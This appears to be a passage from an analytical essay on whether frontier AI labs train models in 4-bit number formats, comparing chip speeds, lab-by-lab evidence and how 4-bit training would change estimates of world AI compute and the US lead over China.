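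IFP doesn't name the experts, so we can't tell which labs they knew about. The finding also helped IFP's argument against selling Hopper chips to China, because those chips look more valuable if Blackwell's 4-bit speed goes unused. But IFP calculated its results both with and without that speed.

The bigger limitation is that labs had hardly had a chance to train in 4 bits. At that point IFP knew of no published model trained on Blackwell chips in any format. It estimated that Blackwell would make up about 65% of the combined 8-bit capacity of installed Hopper and Blackwell chips by the end of 2025, but the models then in use had been trained on older clusters. We can't infer from a model trained on Hopper whether its developer would have used 4-bit arithmetic if the chips had supported it.

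OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Eassa wrote in *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA* that OpenAI had trained and deployed the model on NVIDIA systems, including Hopper and the GB200.

### Which chips are faster at 4 bits

IFP also wrote that Google's and Amazon's chips did not support 4-bit training. For Amazon this was slightly out of date. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2 December 2025) lists MXFP4 among the formats of the new Trainium3 chip. But IFP was right about speed, since AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* gives the same peak for MXFP4 as for MXFP8, 2,517 trillion operations a second. 4-bit numbers save memory and take less time to move, but Trainium3 doesn't multiply them any faster than 8-bit ones. The older Trainium2 doesn't support MXFP4.

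Amazon originally promised that Trainium4 would have at least six times Trainium3's FP4 performance and three times its FP8 performance, which would make 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit. In December 2026 AWS chief executive Matt Garman raised the FP4 figure to ten times, according to Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* reported that the first servers should start running in the second half of 2027.

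Google introduced two chips in April 2026, the TPU 8t for pretraining and the TPU 8i for running models (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). The 8t is Google's first training chip with native FP4, which doubles the speed of its matrix unit to a peak of 12.6 PFLOPS, between NVIDIA's GB200 (10 PFLOPS) and GB300 (15 PFLOPS).

The table compares dense peak speeds in PFLOPS. The 8-bit figure for the TPU 8t is half its FP4 peak. The Trainium4 figures are Trainium3's scaled by Amazon's multiples, assuming Amazon hasn't changed its 8-bit target. The Ascend 910C figure is derived from IFP's comparison with the H200.

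| Chip | 8-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit relative to 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t | 6.3 | 12.6 | 2× |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.3 | none | – |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1× |
| Amazon Trainium4 (target) | 7.6 | 25 | 3.3× |
| AMD MI355X | 5 | 10 | 2× |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.5 | none | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950 (roadmap) | 1 | 2 | 2× |

Huawei's Ascend 950 series can compute in 4 bits, unlike the 910C, which was the best Chinese chip when IFP wrote that Huawei's chips couldn't. By Huawei's figures, an Ascend 950 running in 4 bits would match the peak 8-bit speed of an H200. IFP expected no Huawei chip to compete with the H200 before the end of 2027. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei chips may therefore have a stronger reason than most to make 4-bit training work.

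### The evidence by lab

The grades in the next table describe the evidence for each lab's pretraining format. "Documented" means the developer has described the format, and "reported" means journalists or other outsiders have. "Inferred" means the format is deduced from the hardware or other indirect evidence, and "unknown" means the evidence doesn't favour any particular format.

| Lab | Main training chips | Faster at 4 bits than at 8? | Pretraining format | Grade |
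|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | NVIDIA Hopper, then Blackwell | Yes, on Blackwell | Low precision for GPT-4.5; format of GPT-6 unclear | Unknown for GPT-6 |
| Anthropic | Amazon Trainium, Google TPU, NVIDIA | Not on Trainium2 or 3 | Probably 8 or 16 bits on Trainium | Inferred |
| Google DeepMind | Google TPU | Yes, from TPU 8t | 4 bits planned or under test | Inferred |
| xAI | NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Yes, on Blackwell | Unclear | Unknown |
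| Meta | NVIDIA | Yes, on Blackwell | FP8 for Llama 4; unclear for Muse | Documented for Llama 4 |
| DeepSeek | NVIDIA Hopper | No | FP8 | Documented |
| Moonshot | NVIDIA Hopper | No | 16 bits for Kimi K2 | Documented |
| Alibaba | Mostly NVIDIA | Depends on the chip | FP8 for Qwen3.5 | Documented |

No entry is graded "reported". The account from experts IFP spoke to comes closest, but it is a year old and doesn't identify individual labs.

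### OpenAI

OpenAI has the hardware to train in 4 bits and a large incentive to do so. GPT-6 Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang said these were Grace Blackwell chips in 72-GPU racks and that another 400,000 GPUs would follow, according to The Next Web (2026).

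If 4-bit arithmetic made such a run 20% faster than 8-bit arithmetic, about the speedup NVIDIA measured in its first tests on B200s, OpenAI would gain as much as it would from 20,000 more GPUs. This estimate ignores any loss in quality, but it shows why even a modest speedup would justify a serious research effort.

In the February 2025 launch video for GPT-4.5, OpenAI staff mentioned using low-precision training but didn't name the format. It was most likely 8-bit, because the model came out before OpenAI had large Blackwell clusters. In August 2025 NVIDIA listed OpenAI among the organizations it was working with on NVFP4, along with Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft AI, Mistral and Kimi AI. This suggests interest in the format, but not necessarily for training, since NVFP4 is also used to run finished models. Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services may be listed only because they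 rent out NVIDIA chips.

OpenAI's pretraining results are another possible source of evidence. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports the log-perplexity of its base models (their average prediction loss) on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast.

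The timing of the faster decline fits the arrival of large Blackwell clusters, but 4-bit training can explain only a small part of it. A new number format raises effective compute once, by at most a factor of two or three and probably much less, while the faster decline has continued through several models. More chips and better designs could both have contributed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports Pachocki's statement that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's 2026 models.

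A loss gap from 4-bit training could easily go unnoticed in such a curve. OpenAI's recent models have a loss of around 0.76, so a gap of 1.5%, as in NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight run, would be about 0.011. OpenAI took half a year to make that much progress at the pace of 2022 to 2025, and takes less than a month at the 2026 pace. The curve therefore can't reveal whether Astra's developers accepted a 4-bit loss gap, though closing one would still take compute.

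### Why gpt-oss is not a 4-bit training run

OpenAI released its open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025 with most of their weights in MXFP4. They are the most commonly cited example of a frontier lab "training in 4 bits". IFP also calls this FP4 training, but adds that the training could not use Blackwell's FP4 multipliers.

A 4-bit multiplier needs both inputs to be 4-bit numbers. In gpt-oss, only the weights of the expert layers are in MXFP4. The activations they multiply have more bits, so the chip has to convert the weights to a longer format and multiply at that format's speed. According to OpenAI's model card, the company introduced MXFP4 during post-training, after the long pretraining phase, and trained the models on H100s. An H100 has no 4-bit multipliers, so 4-bit arithmetic can't have sped up any part of the run.

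OpenAI had a good reason to do this anyway. The larger model's 117 billion weights would take up about 234 gigabytes in BF16, but only about 62 gigabytes at MXFP4's 4.25 bits per weight, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. Smaller weights also make answers faster to generate. IFP points out that Hopper chips get this benefit too, since they can store weights in FP4 and multiply in FP8.

Developers may release a model in higher or lower precision than they trained it in, so the download format is a poor guide to the training format. For example, NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra in NVFP4 but also offers it in BF16.

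To show that a lab pretrained in 4 bits, a technical report would have to establish that both inputs to a multiplication were in 4 bits during pretraining and identify the chips used. It should also specify whether the gradients were in 4 bits.

### Anthropic

How likely Anthropic is to pretrain in 4 bits depends on which of its chips it uses. Amazon connected more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips for the company in Project Rainier. These chips can't multiply in MXFP4, and using MXFP4 on Trainium3 wouldn't increase peak speed. Anthropic is therefore much more likely to have used 8 or 16 bits than 4 for any Claude model it pretrained on Trainium.

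IFP went further and said Anthropic had chosen not to use 4-bit training, given its use of Trainium. "Chosen" is probably too strong, since number formats are only one of many reasons to pick a chip. Anthropic also announced in October 2025 that it used TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs as well as Trainium. The newest generations of TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs are faster at 4 bits.

Having several chip suppliers may also slow Anthropic's adoption of 4-bit formats. NVFP4 is an NVIDIA format, Trainium3 supports MXFP4, and each chip needs its own software for scaling and rounding. Small numerical differences between chips matter little for ordinary software, but they matter for reinforcement learning, where the sampler and the trainer should round the same way. Thinking Machines Lab used one 4-bit format throughout on GB300s, but a lab that pretrains and serves models on different chips can't simply do the same.

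AWS lists stochastic rounding, which would help with low precision, as a built-in option on Trainium3. Storing weights in 4 bits would also let the chip generate answers faster, even without faster multiplication. On Trainium3, Anthropic could therefore benefit from 4 bits in reinforcement learning well before it had any reason to use them for pretraining.

### Google DeepMind

Google designs its own training chips, so their design is better evidence of its plans than a purchase of NVIDIA chips would be. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes the TPU 8t and 8i as co-designed for Gemini, and Gupta and Mugazambi mention close collaboration with Google DeepMind. The 8t, the pretraining chip, peaks at 12.6 PFLOPS in FP4, against 10.1 for the 8i, which serves models. Giving the pretraining chip the faster 4-bit unit suggests that Google wants FP4 for training as well as for running finished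 models.

Gupta and Mugazambi also write that the 8t's vector units are better balanced with its matrix unit, so the chip can do more quantization, softmax and normalization while it multiplies matrices. That should reduce the kind of conversion overhead that slows 4-bit runs on NVIDIA's chips.

Google quotes the speed of its training clusters in 4-bit operations. It advertises more than 1,700 exaFLOPS (quintillion operations a second) for a network of over 134,000 TPU 8t chips, which is almost exactly 134,000 times the chip's FP4 peak of 12.6 PFLOPS. At 8 bits, the same network would reach about 850 exaFLOPS. A cluster's headline speed is marketing, though, and NVIDIA also often quotes its fastest format.

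The evidence for actual use is much weaker. Gupta and Mugazambi present native FP4 mainly as a way around memory bottlenecks, and their remark that it preserves accuracy in large models could equally refer to compressed weights or to full 4-bit training. They don't name a Gemini model trained on the chip. A model's release date doesn't settle the question either, because Gemini models trained on earlier TPUs can't have benefited from native FP4. It is reasonable to infer that Google planned for 4-bit pretraining, or at least wanted the option, and that Google DeepMind is testing it, but not yet that Gemini 4 was trained this way.

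### xAI and Meta

xAI had relatively little to gain from 4-bit training in mid-2025. IFP estimates that its Colossus site then held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. At 8 bits these add up to a peak of about 546 exaFLOPS, more than 70% of it from the Hopper chips. Running the GB200s in 4 bits would have raised the total to about 696, a gain of 27% on paper. To get the benefit in a single large run, xAI would also have had to combine chips that computed in different formats, or train on the GB200s alone.

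xAI's incentive to train in 4 bits has grown since then, because its newer clusters consist of Blackwell chips. It could train Grok this way, but there is no confirmation here that it has.

The only firm evidence about Meta's choice of training format is that it trained Llama 4 in FP8. It did so on chips without 4-bit multipliers, so we can't infer from it which format Meta would choose on Blackwell. Meta's use of MXFP8 attention in its advertising model shows that it is willing to use a new low-precision method in production, but 4-bit pretraining of Muse, the family of models that followed Llama, would be a much larger step.

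A lab may no longer use the training method it last published. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 in BF16 but used FP8 for Llama 4, which came out less than a year later.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba

IFP writes that Chinese developers train overwhelmingly on American chips. In August 2026 some leading Chinese models were still trained on NVIDIA hardware, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s Nemotron 3.5 Just Launched*. American export rules have barred the sale of Blackwell chips in China. The US government decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, but that chip has no 4-bit multipliers. Chinese companies can sometimes rent better chips, and IFP says DeepSeek had access to Blackwell through cloud providers.

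DeepSeek's V4 models have 4-bit weights, but here too the company added them through quantization-aware training after pretraining. It released the base models in FP8 and the finished ones with their experts in FP4. During quantization-aware training, the software rounds the expert weights to FP4, then converts them to FP8 before multiplying.

The method fits easily into an existing 8-bit system because the conversion from FP4 to FP8 can be exact. With power-of-two scales, an FP4 value of 1.5 multiplied by a scale of 1/8 gives 0.1875, and a value of 6 multiplied by a scale of 8 gives 48, both of which E4M3 can represent exactly. The conversion adds no rounding as long as the scales within a larger FP8 block don't differ too much. Training adapts the model to 4-bit weights, but every multiplication still runs at 8-bit speed, so V4 fails the same test as gpt-oss.

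DeepSeek also failed to complete a training run on Huawei chips after the Chinese government made it use them, according to IFP. A developer that can't yet rely on a chip to finish a run in a familiar format has little reason to add the risks of 4-bit training.

Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, was more cautious about low precision than its 4-bit releases suggest. It trained Kimi K2 on H800s and stored some activations in FP8 to save memory, but decided against FP8 multiplication because early tests raised concerns about quality. In the later Kimi K2 Thinking, only the expert weights are in INT4, a 4-bit integer format, which Moonshot introduced through quantization-aware training after pretraining. The H800 has no INT4 tensor cores, and the model's pretraining was, if anything, less advanced in its use of low precision than DeepSeek-V3's. Moonshot is listed among NVIDIA's NVFP4 partners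 as Kimi AI, so its plans for later models may be different.

Alibaba described an FP8 training system when it released Qwen3.5 in February 2026. The system keeps sensitive layers in BF16 and, according to Alibaba, made training more than 10% faster. That is close to the gain reported for the Korean model A.X K1 and far below the doubling that the chips' peak speeds would suggest. A lab that gets 10% from the move to 8 bits might reasonably improve its software before attempting the harder move to 4 bits.

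Training on Hopper chips can still get some benefit from 4-bit numbers. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* describes a method that stores and sends data in 4 bits but does the multiplications in 8 bits. Chinese labs could adopt such methods now, but that would not be 4-bit training in the sense that increases a chip's peak speed.

### How much silence tells us

Labs have good reasons not to disclose their training formats. Although NVIDIA has published the basic recipe, a lab that confirmed using NVFP4 would tell competitors that 4-bit training works at the scale of a frontier model. That information is valuable because short tests can rank recipes wrongly, and a problem might not appear until two months into a run on 100,000 GPUs. Details such as which layers have to stay in 8 bits and when to switch to higher precision would be even more valuable.

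Pachocki acknowledged the same trade-off when he published OpenAI's loss figures, writing that competitors would learn more from them about where the company stood and that the decision took some thought. OpenAI published them anyway because it wanted a shared measure for safety standards. Disclosing a model's number format would not serve a similar purpose.

European law requires developers to publish a summary of the content they train on, such as OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). This requirement covers only data, so a developer can comply without publicly disclosing the numerical precision it used in training.

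A simple calculation shows how little an absence of announcements should change our view. Suppose you think a lab is as likely as not to have adopted 4-bit pretraining, and that a lab which had done so would disclose it with probability d. If the lab has disclosed nothing, the probability that it has adopted the method becomes

(1 − d)/(2 − d)

Epoch AI could identify the training format of 32% of the notable models in its database. If 4-bit training at a lab had the same 32% chance of becoming public, the lack of any report would lower the probability that the lab uses it from 50% to about 40%. The chance is probably lower for frontier labs, since many of the models with no known format are recent and prominent. If it were 10%, the probability would fall only to 47%.

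Silence is stronger evidence against adoption by all the leading labs than against adoption by one or two. If five labs had adopted the method and each independently disclosed it with probability d, the chance that none would disclose it is 59% with d = 0.1 and 15% with d = 0.32. The labs' decisions aren't really independent, though, because they compete and have the same reasons for secrecy.

NVIDIA's behaviour provides somewhat better evidence. The company wants customers to use NVFP4 and would benefit greatly from a frontier lab's endorsement, but when it listed companies that use the format in production, it named Black Forest Labs, Radical Numerics, Cognition and Red Hat. In June 2026 it still described Nemotron 3 Ultra as the largest demonstration of stable NVFP4 training it knew of. NVIDIA's engineers work closely with OpenAI and other large customers, so someone at the company would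 probably have known about a larger run at one of those labs.

This makes widespread 4-bit pretraining before mid-2026 somewhat less likely but doesn't rule it out. "Demonstration" may refer only to published work, and NVIDIA can't reveal what customers tell it in confidence. Thinking Machines Lab made a similar statement about Inkling 2 Small in November, but a start-up knows even less than NVIDIA about its competitors' private runs.

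Labs release models some time after training them, which also delays evidence of 4-bit training. NVIDIA published its recipe in September 2025. A lab that tested it for some months and started a large run in spring 2026 might not have released the model until the autumn or later. Labs may have trained in FP8 for a year or more before outsiders found out, and by that standard it would be early to expect firm evidence about 4-bit training.

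Labs may also have adopted 4 bits for only part of their training. They would most likely start with reinforcement learning, because generating answers gains the most from 4-bit weights. IFP found in 2025 that companies were already trying to run finished models in FP4, and much of the software for doing so can also generate answers during training. A lab that generated answers in FP4 but pretrained in FP8 would be using 4-bit arithmetic to train its models, but most of its pretraining compute would still run at 8-bit speed.

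## What 4-bit training would add to the compute of a chip stock

If every lab with suitable chips switched to 4-bit training, the world's training compute would probably grow by 3 to 12%, given the chips sold by late 2026 and the speedups that developers typically measure. Most published counts of the world's AI compute would not show this gain, because they rate chips by their 8-bit speed. Counts based on peak 4-bit speed would overstate it several times over.

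### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of the largest chipmakers' sales, measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. For chips without 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the 16-bit speed instead.

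Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that the major labs now widely use 8-bit formats for training and running models. It adds that the choice rarely matters, since peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. That rule worked well for older chips but doesn't hold for several of the newest ones.

American export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP). According to IFP, TPP is a chip's dense speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. If the chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. A B300 at its rack speed scores 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 in 8 bits and 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 in 4 bits, so its official score is 60,000.

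The table converts peak speeds into H100-equivalents in three ways. The last column compares each chip's fastest format with an H100 running in 8 bits.

| Chip | By 8-bit speed | By TPP | By speed in its fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Rubin | 8.8 | 8.8 | 17.7 |
| Google TPU 8t | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

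The first column applies if nobody trains with 4-bit arithmetic, and the last applies if everybody does, at full peak speed and with no loss of quality. TPP counts a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one. A GB200 does twice as many operations in 4-bit as in 8-bit, so its TPP doesn't change, while a GB300 does three times as many, so its TPP is 1.5 times as high.

The GB300's measured gains from 4-bit training are between 1.3 and 1.7 times, which happens to be closer to the gain TPP implies than to the gain in peak speed. TPP weights each operation by its bits, though there is no good reason to think that an operation's value is proportional to them.

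Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) also counts in H100-equivalents but defines them by TPP. It is part of AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and projects that the world's stock will grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. The two definitions have given similar totals so far. Dean expected 18 million by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by then.

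The definitions matter more for newer chips. Dean projected, based on 16-bit arithmetic, that a Rubin would be about 6 times as fast as an H100. NVIDIA's specification makes it 4 times as fast in 16 bits and 8.8 times in 8 bits, so the forecast was too high for 16-bit arithmetic and too low for 8-bit. Pilz and colleagues measured supercomputers by their 16-bit speed, which would put a Rubin at less than half its value in Epoch AI's count.

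### The multiplier

To see what 4-bit training adds, take the 8-bit training capacity of a chip stock as 1. Three numbers then determine the new total:

multiplier = 1 + f × a × (S − 1)

Here f is the share of training capacity on chips that are faster in 4 bits than in 8, and a is the adoption rate, the share of that capacity whose owners train in 4 bits. S is the achieved speedup over 8-bit training. If half the capacity is on such chips, half of that is used to train in 4 bits, and those runs become 20% faster, the multiplier is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.05.

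Epoch AI's chip-by-chip estimates can be used to calculate f up to about October 2025. The estimates total 18.1 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips account for 6.4 million of these and AMD's MI350 series for 0.1 million, together 36% of the total. The other chips in the data, including Google's TPUs up to v7 and Amazon's Trainium2, do not multiply faster in a 4-bit floating-point format.

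The true share may have been slightly higher. NVIDIA's chief executive said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding China, while Epoch AI's revenue model gives 2.54 million. With NVIDIA's figure, f is about 40%.

No comparable breakdown covers 2026, so this estimate is rough. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which would bring the 18.1 million to about 47 million by late 2026. If NVIDIA supplied 60% of the additions, about its share of the existing stock, and nearly all of its new chips were Blackwell, f has risen to about 50%. Google's new TPU 8t would push f higher. Google's TPU shipments through Broadcom, its main manufacturing partner, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, but that total isn't broken down by TPU model.

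### A lab's own share

A single lab's f can differ widely from the world average. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.48 Hopper GPUs for every Blackwell GPU at the end of 2025. Each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100s, so Blackwell supplied about 63% of the two generations' combined capacity at OpenAI.

OpenAI could raise the share further by choosing where to train. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the rest to serve users. With 63% of its capacity on Blackwell, it could in principle have done all its training there and served users with the older chips, which would have made its f equal to 1. But Blackwell chips are also very good at serving models, so keeping them for training would give up some serving capacity.

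Anthropic's f was much lower. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 accounted for about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025, and NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs for the rest. If the rest had all been NVIDIA chips, in the same mix as OpenAI's, f would have been about a third. If half of the rest was TPUs, f was about a sixth. Anthropic has since rented a lot of capacity from xAI and others, so these figures are probably out of date.

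The formula also adds together the compute of all the chips in the stock, which works for a lab running many separate experiments. A single large run can't easily mix number formats, so a lab planning its next flagship model should use the f of the cluster it will train on, which is usually 0 or 1.

### How far peak speeds overstate the gain

The next table shows the multiplier at full adoption (a = 1) for four values of S. The first is Thinking Machines Lab's pretraining gain with a 4-bit forward pass. The second and third are typical of NVIDIA's tests of full 4-bit training on smaller models, and the last is the peak ratio of a GB300.

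| Speedup over 8 bits (S) | World stock, late 2025 (f = 0.36) | World stock, late 2026 (f ≈ 0.5) | Cluster of suitable chips (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 1.2 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 1.3 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

At the peak speedup of 3, switching to 4 bits would double the compute of the late-2026 stock, but at a speedup of 1.2 it would add only 10%. Using the peak figure overstates the gain by a factor of (3 − 1)/(S − 1), whatever the values of f and a. That factor is 25 for a speedup of 1.08, 10 for 1.2 and about 7 for 1.3.

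The last row is also too high for the actual mix of chips, since a B200 is only twice as fast in 4 bits as in 8. Rating every chip sold by October 2025 at its own 4-bit peak raises the total by 8.9 million H100-equivalents, or 49%, from 18.1 million to about 27 million. A speedup of 1.2 would add 1.3 million.

Frontier models may gain more than the middle rows show. At 1.73, NVIDIA's best matched result on GB300s, the late-2026 multiplier would be about 1.37, but GB300s are only part of the stock.

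### What the loss gap takes back

To include the cost of a worse model, divide S by q, the factor by which the rounding reduces the value of each operation:

multiplier = 1 + f × a × (S/q − 1)

The scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues can turn a loss gap into a value for q. If a developer always chooses the best combination of weights and tokens, and each weight takes 6 operations per token, the law reduces to

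L = 1.817 + 2,700/C^0.178

where C is the number of training operations. For a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, the loss is about 1.869. Only 0.052 of that depends on compute, and the rest is the law's estimate of what no model can predict. A gap of 0.34%, the figure from NVIDIA's short BF16 tests of Nemotron 3 Ultra, is 0.0064, or about an eighth of the part that compute can reduce. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, the gap is expensive:

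q = (1 + 0.0064/0.052)^(1/0.178) ≈ 1.9

By this law, the 4-bit run would be worth only about half as much as an 8-bit run with the same number of operations. It would have to be 1.9 times as fast to make up the difference, and no published training run has achieved that. With a speedup of 1.2, the loss gap would have to stay below about 0.09% for the 4-bit run to match the 8-bit run.

This is probably far too pessimistic, because the law already overestimated the extra tokens needed in NVIDIA's comparison of two 4-bit formats. The rate from that comparison, 36% more tokens per percentage point of loss, gives a q of only 1.11, which is probably too optimistic for longer runs. NVIDIA measured the gap against BF16, and the gap to an 8-bit run may be smaller.

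The two values also reflect uncertainty about how rounding damage scales with model size. If 4-bit training always raised the loss by the same percentage, its compute benefit would shrink as models got larger, because the gap would be a growing share of the reducible loss. If it made a fixed share of the weights useless, as in the scaling law of Castro and colleagues, the benefit would stay about the same at every size. The percentage gap has generally been smaller in larger models, which fits the second description better.

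A developer can also avoid most of the problem by finishing the run at higher precision. NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight model matched its 8-bit baseline when it used a BF16 forward pass for the last 18% of its training tokens. If doing this last phase entirely in 8 bits works as well as BF16, which NVIDIA hasn't reported testing, the run takes 0.82/S + 0.18 times as long as an 8-bit run, so a speedup of S = 1.2 falls to 1.16.

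The table compares these options for the late-2026 stock, with f = 0.5 and full adoption.

| Speedup (S) | No loss gap | 0.34% gap at NVIDIA's rate | 0.34% gap by the scaling law | Last 18% in 8 bits, no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 1.08 |
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.85 | 1.28 | 1.60 |

Where a value is below 1, labs would do better to stay in 8 bits. The last column is the most realistic, because developers can choose that option whenever the loss gap turns out to be large. In that column, the three lower speedups give gains of 3 to 12%. If frontier runs reached a speedup of 1.73, NVIDIA's best result, the gain would be about 26%.

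### The American lead over China

In December 2025 IFP estimated that the United States would get 21 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026 when measured at 8-bit speeds, and 49 times as much at 4-bit speeds. Both estimates assume no exports to China and no smuggling.

4-bit arithmetic accounts for the whole difference between the two figures, and the formula above reproduces it. IFP assumed that chips able to compute in 4 bits would make up 70% of American production, with 63% from NVIDIA and 7% from Google. It counted only half of Google's output because Google's TPUs supported only a 4-bit integer format that is useful for running models. IFP also assumed that a B300 computes three times as fast in 4 bits as in 8. With full adoption, the multiplier is 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.4, and 2.4 × 21 is about 50. IFP applied no multiplier to China's own chips because it considered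 them unable to compute in 4 bits.

With achieved speedups instead of peak ones, the lead changes little. It would be 22 times with S = 1.08, 24 times with 1.2 and 25 times with 1.3. Even with 1.73, it would be only 32 times. IFP expected the true figure to fall between its two estimates because companies would adopt 4-bit arithmetic only partly. The measured speeds suggest that the figure for training is very close to the lower estimate.

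An earlier IFP report put the lead at 31 times, using TPP. That is about 1.5 times the 8-bit figure, the same as the ratio between a B300's two TPP scores. Readers who saw all three numbers without their definitions might think the estimates disagreed about how many chips each country would make.

The 4-bit gain also depends on China's chips. Huawei's Ascend 950 is designed to be twice as fast in 4 bits as in 8. If all the chips China makes in 2026 could do this, IFP's figure of 49 would fall to about 25. If the chips that gain from 4-bit training achieved a speedup of 1.2 in both countries, the American lead would be about 20 times, slightly less than with 8-bit training, because 30% of American production would gain nothing. This is an extreme case, since China will still be making older chips, but it shows that 4-bit training favours the United States only while American chips are better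 suited to it than Chinese ones.

The size of the 4-bit speedup matters more for exports. IFP estimated that an H200 cluster offers 70% as much 8-bit training per dollar as a B300 cluster, but only about 20% as much if the B300s use their full 4-bit speed. If 4-bit training were 1.3 times as fast as 8-bit, the figure would be about 54%. Compared with the chips American labs buy, an exported H200 is therefore much more useful to a Chinese lab than one would expect from the 4-bit specifications. IFP estimated that with unlimited H200 exports, the American lead would be between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and the use of 4-bit arithmetic.

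### A fourfold gain in price-performance

Another estimate combines the switch to 4 bits with a new generation of chips. One forecast held that by 2027–28, pretraining might get almost four times as much compute per dollar as earlier trends implied. It was based on a planned NVIDIA rack that combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 144 cheaper Rubin CPX chips, and it works in four steps:

1. A GB200 rack has 72 GPUs that each do 5 PFLOPS in 8 bits, for a total of 360.
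2. The forecast expected 25 PFLOPS in 4 bits from each Rubin GPU and 15 from each CPX chip. The new rack would then reach 72 × 25 + 144 × 15, or about 4,000 PFLOPS, which is 11 times as much.
3. The new rack might cost 1.5 times as much, which leaves a gain of about 7.3 times per dollar.
4. A better manufacturing process would normally have doubled performance per dollar anyway. Dividing by 2 leaves about 3.7 times.

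The same GB200 rack does 720 PFLOPS in 4 bits. So a factor of 2 in the 3.7 comes from changing the number format, and the remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from the hardware, mainly the extra CPX chips and a design with more space for arithmetic. If 4-bit training is only 1.2 times as fast as 8-bit training in practice, the 3.7 falls to about 2.2. That would still be a large improvement, but a developer who stayed in 8 bits would get most of it.

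The hardware part is uncertain too. NVIDIA now gives 35 PFLOPS as Rubin's 4-bit training speed, which would raise the estimate to about 4.3. But CPX chips lack the fast memory and networking of ordinary Rubin GPUs, and NVIDIA designed them for processing users' prompts. They would be good value for pretraining only if developers could keep their utilization high. A rack with only the 72 Rubin GPUs would reach 2,520 PFLOPS in 4-bit training, or 7 times the GB200 rack's 8-bit speed. The format would account for a factor of 2 and the chip for a factor of 3.5.

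In 2026 the same forecaster instead assumed that even the largest models would still be pretrained in 8 bits through 2031, because Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in 8 bits as in 16, while earlier chips were only twice as fast. NVIDIA probably would not have devoted so much of the chip to 8-bit arithmetic if it expected its largest customers to stop training in 8 bits soon. This evidence is indirect, but NVIDIA knows its customers' plans.

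### Effect on growth rates

A new number format gives a chip stock a one-time increase in compute. While labs are switching, effective compute grows faster than the number of chips. Once all labs have switched, growth returns to its earlier rate, but from a higher level.

Optimistic readings of the peak speeds suggest that 4-bit training would eventually double the compute of a chip stock. If the switch took four to five years, this doubling would raise the annual growth factor by about 15 to 19% (2^(1/5) − 1 to 2^(1/4) − 1) during the switch. Compute that was otherwise growing 2.5 times a year would grow 2.9 to 3.0 times instead. If the final gain were only 20%, the growth factor would be about 4 to 5% higher, or 2.6 instead of 2.5. A faster switch would raise annual growth by more, but for fewer years.

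Ordinary growth is much larger. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives three rates that are useful for comparison:

| Trend | Growth per year | Time to grow by 20% | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | 6 weeks | 5 months |
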